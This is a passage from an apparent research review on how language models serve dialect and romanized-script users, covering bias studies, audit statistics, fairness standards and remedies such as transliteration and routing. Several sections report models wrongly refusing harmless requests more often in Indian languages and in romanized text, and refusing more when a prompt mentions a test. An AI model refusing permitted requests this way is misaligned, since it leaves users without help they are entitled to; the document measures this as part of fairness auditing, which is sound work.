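S and A are the standard and African American English continuations, and s and a are the corresponding openings. A positive value means that the model favors standard English overall. All six models had positive values no matter how the tweets were split, and the highest values came from tweets with constructions such as "ain't nobody".

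But a positive value can occur without a preference for correcting people, because informal words often have several spellings and the model has to divide its probability among them, as it does with romanized Hindi. Even a model that expected dialect could therefore give any exact dialect sentence a lower probability than its standard equivalent. There is reasonable evidence that these models lean toward standard English, but most of it does not show that they "silently correct" people, since the main tests did not ask them to edit text.

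The same study found that dialect can change how a model labels the mood of a post. To limit the effect of translation errors, the researchers kept only posts whose original and back-translated dialect versions received the same label, and only if native speakers had judged the back-translation natural. Gemma still gave the standard version of these posts a different label 13% of the time, and Llama did so 48% of the time. A company that uses a model to find angry customers could therefore miss some because of how they write.

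### The steering remedy

The researchers then tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs and needs no further training. They passed 7,000 pairs of openings through each model and averaged the difference between its activity on the dialect and standard versions. This gave a direction for each layer, pointing from standard English toward African American English. To choose where to use it, they disrupted the dialect words in the input and found the four layers where restoring the original activity did most to bring back dialect continuations. At those layers, they added the direction to the model's activity:

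h′ = h + βwv

Here h is the original activity, v is the dialect direction, w is the layer's weight and β is the overall strength. The table shows how often each model chose the dialect continuation after a dialect opening, on 2,000 new pairs. For comparison, the researchers used LoRA, a form of further training that uses little compute.

| Model | Unchanged | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
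| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering raised the rate by 18 to 24 points and barely affected choices after standard openings. It also made mood labels more consistent and changed scores on general knowledge and math tests by no more than 2.5 points. Three native speakers compared continuations of 200 openings without knowing which model was steered. They judged the steered version a better dialect match 73% of the time, compared with 10% for the original, and called it exaggerated much less often. All three belonged to the research team, so an outside panel would be more convincing.

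The exact rates are again uncertain, because Gemma continued in dialect 63% of the time in the main test but only 43% here before steering, a difference too large to be chance. The improvement is more reliable because every method was tested on the same pairs. However, it does not show that users would get better answers, and steering requires access to a model's internal activity.

### Comparing two messages side by side

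Bias can also depend on whether a model rates one text at a time or two together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version written by a crowdworker. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models rated each tweet alone in one condition and both versions together in the other.

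When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard versions as more articulate, with a Cohen's d of about 0.6 to 0.7, but differences in determination were negligible. Side-by-side comparison widened most gaps. DeepSeek-V3's effects grew by about 52% on average and were large for 11 of the 12 traits. Naming the dialects in the prompt widened the side-by-side gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show more bias in side-by-side comparisons.

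The size of the bias is hard to judge because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, crowdworkers often made the standard versions of these tweets more formal and removed swear words. A model could reasonably rate such a version as more polite, and presenting the two versions together would make the difference more obvious.

Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions the score it had given the standard one. The training narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others. Their paper gives conflicting accounts of which traits improved. For example, it lists intelligence as a success in one place and as a failure in another.

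An ordinary chat involves one person's message, so a bias that appears when a model compares texts side by side would not directly affect the answer. It matters more when a model ranks job applications or decides which support request to handle first. It could also matter in training, where developers often have one model choose between two replies. If one reply were in Hinglish and the other in English, the model might favor the English one for its style.

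### What applies to romanized text

The Rufus result is the most relevant to Hinglish because it shows that one missing word can make a chatbot mistake the purpose of a clear question. A Hinglish shopper who shortens "Yeh jacket machine washable hai?" by leaving out *hai* ("is") produces almost the same string of keywords as the question in that test. The effect of typos is also relevant, since romanized messages often combine clipped grammar with irregular spelling.

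The size of these gaps does not carry over to romanized or code-mixed text. African American English shares most of its vocabulary with standard English, so a model can draw on its extensive training in English. Using an embedding model, Yang found an average similarity of 0.92 between tweets in the dialect and their standard English versions, compared with 0.53 to 0.87 for translations into other languages. Romanized Hindi could therefore be considerably harder for a model to process. Social associations may not carry over either, since stereotypes about Black Americans are poor evidence of what a model associates with someone who types in Hinglish.

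There appears to be no published test of a reward model on Hinglish or Arabizi. *M-RewardBench* (2024) translates the prompts and replies in RewardBench into 23 languages. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores higher on M-RewardBench than the models originally tested. *Relic* (2025) tests reward models on translated data in 13 Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports collecting 98,744 preference pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam for an unreleased reward model. None of these projects appears to treat romanized text as a separate category.

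*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) comes closest, with an experiment that placed Hindi content inside an English wrapper. The researchers set separate thresholds so that a Skywork reward model would accept half of the items in each language. The model gave Hindi text higher scores, so the threshold was −13.45 for Hindi and −22.06 for English. A language-identification program mistook the mixed items for English, and 75% of them passed the lower English threshold.

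This error goes in the opposite direction from the penalty that Mire and colleagues found for rule-generated dialect. A developer who filtered replies this way could let through more bad ones for people who mix Hindi and English. The experiment does not show whether the reward model can tell a good Hinglish reply from a bad one.

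## How to measure whether service is equal

Most of the gaps in the previous sections have more than one possible cause, because different people wrote the messages, a program chose the spellings, or the scoring favored English. A sound test would send an assistant the same realistic requests written in several forms and compare the replies pair by pair.

Harvey and colleagues audited Amazon's shopping assistant as an example of a general five-step method: choose a chatbot, collect realistic requests, rewrite them in each dialect, collect the replies, and compare their quality. They wrote the method for English dialects but expect it to work for other differences, such as language. It suits differences in script equally well.

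### From requests to replies

Outside auditors often can't automate messages to a company's chatbot. They can type the requests by hand, which limits the size of the test, or build a copy from the same model and instructions. Harvey and colleagues warn that a copy may be meaningless unless the auditor knows both. Even a close copy can lack parts of the original. Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, Khanmigo, uses a calculator for arithmetic, so arithmetic mistakes by a copy without one would not be evidence about the real tutor.

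The test requests should match what people use the chatbot for. Ideally, users supply them, but the example questions that companies publish are a reasonable substitute.

Auditors also need to decide what counts as a good reply, which depends on the task. Declining to answer a direct question is usually poor service from a shop's chatbot, but a tutor may do it so that the student works out the answer. A good reply to the loan request would correctly explain what to do, in a language and script the writer can read.

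Harvey and colleagues sent each prompt to Amazon's assistant only once because it always gave the same reply to the same prompt. Many assistants vary their replies, and an auditor testing one of these would need several replies per prompt to avoid mistaking chance for an effect of script. The prompts also shouldn't mention a test, since Garg and colleagues found that this makes models refuse more.

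### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired test, the two versions must differ only in the feature under study. Harvey and colleagues show how easily this goes wrong. Their example is a dataset of paired tweets that earlier researchers used to measure bias against African American English. The original tweets came from a collection of 830,000 that a statistical method had linked to the dialect, and crowdworkers rewrote the originals in standard English.

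The crowdworkers had instructions to expand acronyms such as "lol", correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which makes a tweet more formal without changing its dialect. They also made changes nobody had requested, such as turning "that's funny" into "that is funny". They were supposed to keep all swear words except one racial slur, but Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words and found more in the original than in the rewritten version over 10% of the time. A model that rates the original as ruder may therefore be reacting to the swearing.

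This doesn't prove that the earlier findings of bias were wrong, because Harvey and colleagues did not repeat those experiments with cleaner pairs. They suggest comparing the tweets with others that people wrote in more standard English. That would probably remove the difference in formality, but it would introduce a difference in topic.

Romanized text carries the same risk. A person who is asked to rewrite a Devanagari question in Hinglish might also shorten it, drop a polite word and add English terms. Making these changes in steps is safer.

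| Version | Request | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | इस कर्ज़ के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा? | – |
| Romanized, full spelling | Is karz ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? | Script |
| Romanized, clipped spelling | Is krz k liye mjhe kya krna pdega? | Spelling |
| Hinglish, clipped spelling | Is loan k liye mjhe kya krna pdega? | One English word |

If an assistant answers the first two versions well but consistently fails on the third, the clipped spelling is the likely cause. A test that used only full spellings would miss this problem.

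### Sources of test text

An auditor can get the different versions from four main sources.

| Source | Realism | Control over content | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own messages | Highest | Low, since different people ask different things | Moderate, mostly for privacy protection and labeling |
| Hired speakers who rewrite requests | High if they type as they normally would | High | High |
| Rule-based programs | Often low | High | Very low |
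| Language models | Varies by language and model | Fairly high, but the meaning can change | Low |

Khullar and colleagues used real WhatsApp messages for realism and a machine-translated set of health prompts for control. They found a script gap in both, so their conclusion is stronger than it would be from either dataset alone.

Harvey and colleagues prefer text from speakers of the dialect and recommend rule-based programs when that is too expensive. They advise against language models, which tend to exaggerate dialect. Rules can also distort a comparison. The program they used, Multi-VALUE, adds each dialect feature with a probability of 100%, 60% or 30%, depending on how common linguists consider it. Its database lists 76 features for Appalachian English, 19 of them pervasive, but 32 for Chicano English, one of them pervasive. This is why many Chicano prompts did not change, while some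 Appalachian prompts changed so much that the researchers had to regenerate them.

Multi-VALUE works only in English, so researchers who need large amounts of romanized or mixed text often use language models to write it. Sheth and colleagues cite human evaluations that found only 60–65% of such synthetic mixed text acceptable. *IndicTalk* reports that its generated conversations are about equally good in native and romanized script, but the scores came from two language models, one of which had also helped write the conversations, and native speakers might disagree.

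Using real people matters even more when a test involves a whole conversation. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent completed 50.6% of the tasks for speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. But all the standard American English speakers were white and all the African American English speakers were Black, so dialect may not be the only cause.

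The researchers also had a language model play the customer, as many benchmarks do. They compared the agent's success with simulated and human customers at six levels of difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 points for speakers of standard American English and 18.9 for Indian participants. A benchmark with simulated customers would therefore have been least accurate for the people an equal-service audit most needs to include.

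For romanized writing, the best compromise is probably to hire native speakers to write each request as they would type it on their phones, then compare the spelling and length of these requests with real messages. Programs and language models can help extend such a test, but only after native speakers have checked a sample of the output. Even then, Harvey and colleagues caution that generated text can reveal bias against a way of writing but not against the people who write that way.

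### Calculating the gap

Once each reply has a quality score, the service gap is the average difference between paired requests. For the script gap, this is

gap = (1/n) Σ (Nᵢ − Rᵢ)

where n is the number of pairs, Nᵢ is the score of the reply to request i in native script, and Rᵢ is the score of the reply to the romanized version. The simplest scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose an auditor sends 200 requests in both scripts, with these invented results.

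| | Romanized succeeds | Romanized fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Native script succeeds** | 134 | 26 |
| **Native script fails** | 10 | 30 |

The assistant succeeds on 160 of 200 native-script requests (80%) and 144 of the 200 romanized versions (72%), a gap of 8 percentage points. The pairs with different outcomes give the same gap. Only the native-script version succeeds in 26 pairs and only the romanized version in 10, and (26 − 10)/200 = 8%.

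To judge whether chance could explain this gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of mismatched pairs:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs that succeed only in native script and c is the number that succeed only in romanized text. If script made no difference, b and c should be about equal. The 164 pairs with the same outcome in both scripts don't affect the statistic because they favor neither. The statistic is 16²/36, or about 7.1. A value this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the gap is probably real. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives 15²/36, or 6.25, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

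Pairing makes a gap considerably easier to detect. If the auditor had sent 200 native-script requests and 200 unrelated romanized ones, the difference between the same success rates, 80% and 72%, would not have been significant at the 5% level. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired calculation typically required about 2.15 times as many test items as the paired one.

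A significant result can still be imprecise. The margin of error in the invented case is about 6 points in either direction, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 14 points. It is also useful to know how small a gap a test can reliably find. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, gives a formula for the smallest gap that a paired test would detect 80% of the time. At the 5% significance level it is

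smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(p/n)

where p is the share of pairs with different outcomes. With 36 mismatches in 200 pairs, p is 0.18 and the result is 8.4 points. To detect a gap of 3 points at the same rate of mismatches, the auditor would need almost 1,600 pairs. A test with 200 pairs that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence of equal service.

These calculations treat the pairs as independent. Ten spellings of one question provide less information than ten different questions, so the analysis should group spellings of the same question, as Garg et al. did with translations of the same prompt. Testing many languages and models separately also produces false alarms. With 24 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if there were no gaps. Garg et al. and Harvey et al. both corrected for this.

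### The language part and the script part

A comparison between English and romanized Hindi combines two differences. Adding a native-script version separates them:

English − romanized = (English − native) + (native − romanized)

The first bracket is the gap due to language, and the second is the gap due to script. If the assistant in the invented case succeeded on 85% of the same requests in English, the total gap would be 13 percentage points, 5 from language and 8 from script.

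The language part and the script part of a gap can have opposite signs. If an assistant did 5 points better in Devanagari than in English and 5 points worse in romanized Hindi than in Devanagari, a test without Devanagari would find no gap, even though a person who switched from Devanagari to Latin letters would get worse service. In Khullar and colleagues' test on real health messages, most models did about as well in native script as in English, or slightly better, so nearly all of the gap between English and romanized text came from the script. In Singh's test of Hindi and synthetic Hinglish, by contrast, most of the loss seemed to come from the language, although replies in English may have exaggerated it.

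For mixed text, comparing romanized Hindi with a fourth version, Hinglish spelled the same way, measures the effect of mixing. The effect of script can have two causes, since a romanized request usually calls for a romanized reply. An assistant might understand the request perfectly but write romanized Hindi badly. Asking for replies in both scripts to each version would help separate reading problems from writing problems.

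### Who judges the replies

Native speakers are the best judges of whether a reply is useful, but they are expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. If the model makes more mistakes in one script than in another, it can create a false gap or hide a real one. Suppose an assistant answers 80% of requests well in both scripts, but the model wrongly rejects 5% of the good native-script replies and 15% of the good romanized ones. If it makes no other errors, the measured scores are 76% and 68%, an apparent gap of 8 points even though the service is equal. McNemar's test would not reveal the mistake.

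Judges' agreement with native speakers varies by language. Garg and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their judge scored 0.91 in Hindi but 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts caused most of the disagreements. Another language model agreed with the judge at 0.86 or higher in every language, including Telugu, so two models can agree closely with each other and still both differ from a native speaker.

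A language-model judge may also assess one quality well and another badly. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared such judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The judges' scores correlated moderately with the speakers' scores for grammar (0.46) but only weakly for whether the text was proper Bashkir (0.16, not statistically significant). On the second criterion, the judges ranked GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a much newer Russian model, while the speakers ranked the newer model higher. A judge with the same weakness in romanized Hindi could fail to detect a reply that sounds translated.

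It is less clear whether judges favor English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven models a right and a wrong answer to the same question, written in different languages. Most tended to prefer English answers, especially when the question was in English. But Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, had four models compare English answers with their Chinese translations and found no such preference. The models rated 82% to 98% of these comparisons as ties and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. Allowing ties may have hidden weak preferences. Yin also tested only Chinese, while Zhou and colleagues tested 14 languages besides English.

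Yin also found that between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts changed when the whole comparison was in Chinese or a mix of Chinese and English, and that all four judges were most accurate in English. A judge may therefore be less reliable on mixed text even if it has no preference for English. Neither study included romanized text, so the size of the problem for Hinglish is unknown.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work. In 23 of them, researchers had checked the judge against people or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where it was most likely to fail. One team built a judge for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. The review recommends human checks in the target language, at least on a small sample, and conventional measures alongside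 the judge where reference answers exist. Those measures also need checking, since the similarity scores in *The Invisible Gap* favored answers that models had left in English.

For a test of script, native speakers should score a sample of replies in each script without seeing any machine scores, and the auditor should report their agreement with the judge separately for each script. Garg and colleagues' reviewers could see the judge's label. The raters in *The Invisible Gap* received a score from Claude as a reference point, which could have influenced them even though they were told to score every answer from scratch.

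### What equal service could mean

Even a precise measurement doesn't settle whether service is equal, because people can reasonably disagree about what should be equal.

Equal accuracy is the simplest standard. It requires an assistant to succeed equally often whichever way people write, and it gives one figure that is easy to understand. It works well when all mistakes are about equally serious, as in a test of general knowledge, but badly when some are much more serious than others. If 1% of the messages in each script describe an emergency, a model that never reports one is 99% accurate in every script, even though it misses every emergency.

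Another standard requires equal rates for each kind of mistake. For refusals, these rates are the share of harmless requests that the assistant declines and the share of harmful requests that it answers. This standard can conflict with equal accuracy, as in an invented example with 80 harmless and 20 harmful requests in each script.

| | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
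| Harmful requests wrongly answered | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All requests handled correctly | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Accuracy is the same in both scripts, but the assistant is four times as likely to refuse a harmless request written in romanized text. The assistant is also much easier to misuse in native script, which puts other people at risk. An auditor needs to measure how often the assistant refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones, since a developer could eliminate wrong refusals by making it answer everything.

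A model can both refuse more harmless requests and refuse fewer harmful ones in one language than in another. The models Garg and colleagues tested refused more harmless requests in Indian languages than in English. The averages imply that, without the note about a test, the models' refusal rate for harmful requests was also about 4 percentage points lower in Indian languages. Making the models generally more or less cautious in those languages would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

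Equal effort concerns what people have to do to get an answer. Two groups might both get a correct answer 90% of the time, but one might need a single message while the other has to rephrase the question twice or retype it in English. Harvey and colleagues suggest the number of turns in a conversation as one measure of quality. Equal effort is the standard closest to what users experience, but it is the hardest to apply. A short conversation may mean the person got help quickly or gave up, so an auditor has to record whether each person succeeded. Leaving out the people who gave up would make the service look easier to use than it was.

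A minimum standard requires only that the worst-served group get good enough service. For example, a health service might require its assistant to catch at least 95% of emergencies in every language and script. Companies that already set quality thresholds could apply them separately to each way of writing, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for dialects. A minimum standard focuses attention on the people with the most serious problem. But someone has to choose the level, and a minimum of 80% would still allow a gap between 98% accuracy for Hindi in Devanagari and 81% for romanized Hindi.

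### Equality that makes service worse

The choice of standard affects what developers have an incentive to do. Imagine that a company can choose between two versions of an assistant.

| | Native script | Romanized | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Version B | 78% | 78% | 0 points |

Version B is better if the standard is equal accuracy, although it serves everyone worse, and version A is better if the standard is a minimum of 80%. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the move from A to B "levelling down" and argue that many common fairness methods cause it. These methods measure only the difference between groups, so lowering the better score counts as much as raising the worse one.

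Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms people without benefiting anyone, which is especially hard to defend in medicine, where accuracy is valuable in itself. They also argue that it shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and wastes a chance to help those who were already worse off. They propose setting minimum rates for every group instead, so that developers have to raise the lowest ones.

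Their objection applies to losses that are not needed to help the disadvantaged group. If a company moved some of its human raters from English to Hinglish, English replies might get slightly worse while Hinglish replies got much better. That trade-off could well be justified.

The gap itself may also matter. When people compete with each other, for example for jobs, someone whose assistant gives adequate help with an application can still lose out to someone who gets excellent help. A persistent gap may also pressure people to give up their usual way of writing.

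For most assistants, the best main requirement seems to be a minimum standard for each serious kind of mistake, with the size of the gap reported next to it. The minimum protects people from dangerously poor service, and reporting the gap makes it harder for a company to ignore a group that is only just above the minimum. Reporting the scores for both scripts as well would show whether a gap closed because service improved or because it got worse.

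### What benchmarks leave out

No published benchmark appears to measure how much effort people who write in romanized text need to get a usable answer. Khullar and colleagues and Das and colleagues score the response to a single message. Seshadri and colleagues followed whole conversations with real people, but only in English. It also appears that no benchmark has people write the same requests in native script, romanized text and Hinglish, then reports wrong refusals and wrong compliance separately for each form.

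A benchmark for equal service would have to let people type as they normally do and follow them until they get what they need or give up. It would also have to record when someone switches to English or another script.

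## Ways to close the gap

A developer can convert a romanized message before the model acts on it, change the prompt around it, or train the model to handle such text. Conversion and prompting are cheap and quick to add, but they make every affected message slower or more expensive to process. Training costs much more at the start but adds no step when a message arrives.

### Converting the message

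In Khullar and colleagues' triage test, using GPT-4o to convert romanized messages to native script closed most of the performance gap between the two scripts. How well this works elsewhere depends on the converter.

*Beyond Specialization* (Azam, Sadique and colleagues, 2025) tested five general models and IndicXlit, a model built to convert romanized words to native script, on about 124,000 romanized words in ten Indian languages. A conversion counted as correct only if it matched the reference spelling exactly. The table shows average accuracy across four word collections, two of which contain only names.

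| Language | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | IndicXlit | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 64.3% | 62.6% | 58.0% | 51.2% |
| Kannada | 62.5% | 58.5% | 62.9% | 40.5% |
| Bengali | 53.9% | 52.3% | 46.3% | 38.2% |
| Malayalam | 50.9% | 43.5% | 48.4% | 31.6% |
| Punjabi | 40.9% | 39.4% | 38.9% | 31.9% |

Even GPT-4.5 got more than a third of the Hindi words wrong, but these scores probably understate how well it would convert a real message. Names are hard to spell, and a word on its own has no context. Many errors are also harmless. For example, GPT-4o wrote आवाजों for आवाज़ों ("voices"), leaving out a dot that many Hindi writers also omit.

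Other errors change the word. GPT-4o turned कालपी (Kalpi, a town) into कलापी, and IndicXlit turned क़ायल ("convinced") into the meaningless खायल. Occasionally a model translated a word instead of converting it, or stopped partway, as when GPT-4o wrote "ફayetteville" for Fayetteville in Gujarati.

Irregular spelling is a bigger problem. When Azam and colleagues altered the spelling or capitalization of 100 words in each language, GPT-4o converted only 30% of the Hindi words correctly and IndicXlit 12%. Some of the changes, such as *loveLl* for *lowell*, are odder than what people usually type. Further training on about 980,000 word pairs raised GPT-4o's score on the altered Hindi words to 41%. A smaller converter may be cheaper. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) describes one that was trained on 2.7 million pairs and outperformed earlier systems, especially on noisy and mixed text.

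Converting romanized text back to its original script can make a model's output worse if the conversion is poor. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of Bengali dialects, used fixed rules to convert romanized text back to Bengali script, with average character error rates of 0.14 to 0.21. Gemini's output scored 62.1 on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference text, when the input was in the original script, 57.8 when it was romanized, and 55.6 when it had been converted back.

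GPT-4o's character error rate on single Bengali words was similar, at 0.16, so the error rate alone doesn't determine whether conversion helps. Unlike fixed rules, a language model can use the rest of a sentence to work out which word the writer meant, which probably explains why conversion helped with the health messages but not here.

Conversion also hides the user's choice of script from the model, which may then reply in Devanagari to someone who can't read it. A developer who converts messages should keep the original and tell the model which script to use in its reply. The triage experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the models returned only a label and a short explanation.

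### Converting only the uncertain messages

Khullar and colleagues developed a more selective method for triage, which works in three steps.

1. The model labels every message using the ordinary prompt.
2. The system accepts the labels "emergency" and "non-emergency" as final.
3. The system sends each message labeled "insufficient information" back to the model with a different prompt. In a single reply, the model rewrites the message in clean native script, reasons about it and chooses a final label.

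The method targets the most common error on romanized messages, which was to label a clear question "insufficient information". The researchers compared the method with using the second prompt for every message.

| Model | Method | Weighted F1, native | Weighted F1, romanized | Emergencies caught, native | Emergencies caught, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary prompt | 78.5 | 75.9 | 60.6% | 64.3% |
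| GPT-4o | Second prompt for all | 77.7 | 77.7 | 53.9% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | Selective routing | 81.3 | 82.5 | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | Ordinary prompt | 78.2 | 70.5 | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-80B | Second prompt for all | 80.3 | 77.1 | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-80B | Selective routing | 80.7 | 76.4 | 68.7% | 71.5% |

Selective routing raised weighted F1 on romanized messages by about 6 points for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B. It also raised scores on native-script messages, so the gap between scripts shrank by less. After adjusting for the mix of languages, the gap fell from about 5 points to less than 1 for GPT-4o, and from about 10 to 5 for Qwen3-80B.

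Using the second prompt for every message made GPT-4o miss about 13 more of every 100 romanized emergencies, even though its weighted F1 on romanized text rose slightly. In romanized Hindi, the share of emergencies it caught fell from 70% to 56%. A service that chose this method based on weighted F1 alone would have made its triage more dangerous.

The cause of these missed emergencies is unclear, because the second prompt adds both rewriting and written reasoning. In a trial on 500 messages, asking GPT-4o to reason before choosing a label barely changed the share of emergencies it caught (60%, versus 61%). That suggests the rewriting is the cause, since it may remove signs of urgency. But GPT-4o also caught fewer emergencies in native script, where there was less to rewrite, so the two steps together may be responsible.

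Selective routing avoids this loss because the system never reconsiders a message that the model has labeled an emergency. The second step can therefore only add to the emergencies caught. With selective routing, both models caught more romanized emergencies in all six languages.

A weakness of the method is that it also never reconsiders an emergency that the model has labeled "non-emergency". With the ordinary prompt, the four best models mislabeled an average of 15% of romanized emergencies this way. The second step can also change an emergency's label from "insufficient information" to "non-emergency", which is worse if the service would otherwise have asked a follow-up question. The share of emergencies caught doesn't show how often this happens. Even with routing, GPT-4o missed 31% of romanized emergencies, so the method isn't a substitute for human review.

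Khullar and colleagues report that routing cuts output tokens by 76% for GPT-4o and 85% for Qwen3-80B, compared with using the second prompt for every message. But their token counts fall by less, from 329,000 to 249,000 for GPT-4o (24%) and from 668,000 to 319,000 for Qwen3-80B (52%). The 76% and 85% figures appear to be the shares of messages that skip the second step. The model labels those messages in one call and needs two for the rest.

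The researchers designed the method after studying errors in the same set of messages, so it may work somewhat less well on new ones. It also needs a signal of uncertainty, which a triage model can give with its "insufficient information" label. An ordinary assistant can misread a question and answer it confidently. A developer could use the assistant's requests for clarification as the signal, but this would miss those confident mistakes.

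### Adding examples to the prompt

Putting a few solved examples in the prompt is another inexpensive remedy. Das and colleagues tested this on their Indi-RomCoM benchmark, giving each model three examples with the same level of mixing as the question. The table compares accuracy in English and at the heaviest level of mixing.

| Model | English, no examples | English, three examples | Mixed, no examples | Mixed, three examples | Change in gap |
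|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 74.6% | 61.2% | 67.6% | 7.5 → 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 60.5% | 7.3 → 6.7 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 71.0% | 56.1% | 63.1% | 8.1 → 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 57.3% | 47.9% | 55.0% | 2.2 → 2.3 |

The researchers describe the improvement as 7–8%, though at the heaviest level most models gained between 6 and 7 percentage points. English scores rose by almost as much, so the gap hardly changed. The examples probably helped mainly by showing the expected answer format. They are still worth including because users care about getting a correct answer, even if the gap remains.

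Examples in a prompt can also do harm. In the 500-message triage trial, adding three examples to a basic prompt left GPT-4o's weighted F1 at 76.1 but reduced the share of emergencies it caught from 53% to 48%. This drop could be due to chance. However, the only romanized example, "Main ek BP patient hoon" ("I am a BP patient"), was labeled "insufficient information", while the emergency and non-emergency examples were both in native script. A model could learn from this that romanized messages are too vague to judge. A safer set would show every label in both scripts.

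A prompt can also improve the reply. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends giving the model a definition of code-mixing when asking for mixed text, instead of just telling it to act like a bilingual speaker. The guide cites evidence that this produces better mixed text.

### When Latin letters might help

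Gupta and colleagues also recommend romanizing input in languages that don't use Latin letters, which seems to contradict the triage results. Their reason is that the tokenizer is probably the bottleneck. Latin text also shares more tokens with English, which dominates many models' training data. Their main evidence is a 2024 study in which romanized examples, alone or alongside the native script, helped models label and classify text.

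The tokenizer argument for romanized text was stronger for older models. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, romanized Hindi no longer takes fewer tokens than Devanagari. Fewer tokens also don't guarantee better results. In *5-Dialects-BN*, romanized Bengali took fewer tokens than Bengali script but scored lower in all 19 combinations of model and test setting.

The two recommendations also start from different text. Someone following the guide has a correctly spelled sentence in native script and can romanize it consistently. Khullar and colleagues' health service receives romanized messages with irregular spelling, and converting them to native script also standardizes the spelling. Romanizing might therefore help an older or mostly English model that was trained on little text in the native script, while converting to native script is likely to help a model that was trained on a lot of it.

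Romanizing the input may add little for newer models if they already romanize words internally. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration research, highlights Saji and colleagues' finding that some models represent words in Latin letters in their middle layers before producing native script. The survey describes this evidence as early.

For Hindi and Bengali on recent models, romanizing native-script input looks like a poor default. A developer who is unsure could include both the native-script and romanized versions in the prompt and test whether the answers improve, though this would roughly double the number of tokens in the message.

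### Fine-tuning on mixed text

Training could remove the need for these extra steps. Das and colleagues fine-tuned two small Llama models on romanized, code-mixed versions of their seven tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model exactly matched the reference answer on 86.3% of held-out items, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so on 86.4%. The researchers conclude that models need training on code-mixed text and that model size matters little after that training.

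The results are implausibly high, so they don't support this claim. The smaller model got 98.5% of the grade-school math problems right, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, without this fine-tuning, reached only about 80% on mixed math items. Both fine-tuned models also matched every reference answer when breaking questions into steps, a task that usually has many acceptable answers.

The most likely explanation is overlap between the training and test items. Each English item has versions in four languages, so a random split could put a problem's Bengali version in training and its Tamil version in the test. The scores by language are also odd, because both models reached about 99% in Bengali and Tamil but only 70% in Hindi, which had been the easiest of the four languages before training.

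The researchers also don't report how the models scored on these items before training, so the size of the gain is unknown. The experiment shows that a small model can learn the benchmark's format. A better test would use new questions written by people.

Gupta and colleagues recommend keeping the instructions in English during such training and mixing languages only in the content, so that the model can still identify the task. This may suit a company that writes its own instructions, but it could leave a gap for users, who often write their instructions in Hindi, as in the loan request.

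### Nile-Chat

In *Nile-Chat*, Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025) trained models to read and write Egyptian Arabic in Arabic script and Arabizi. They further trained Google's Gemma 3 on about 1.15 billion words from sources such as forums and video transcripts. Very little of this was in Latin letters, so they had Claude convert some of the informal text, which produced 255 million words of Arabizi. They then trained the models on 1.85 million instructions and on pairs of better and worse replies.

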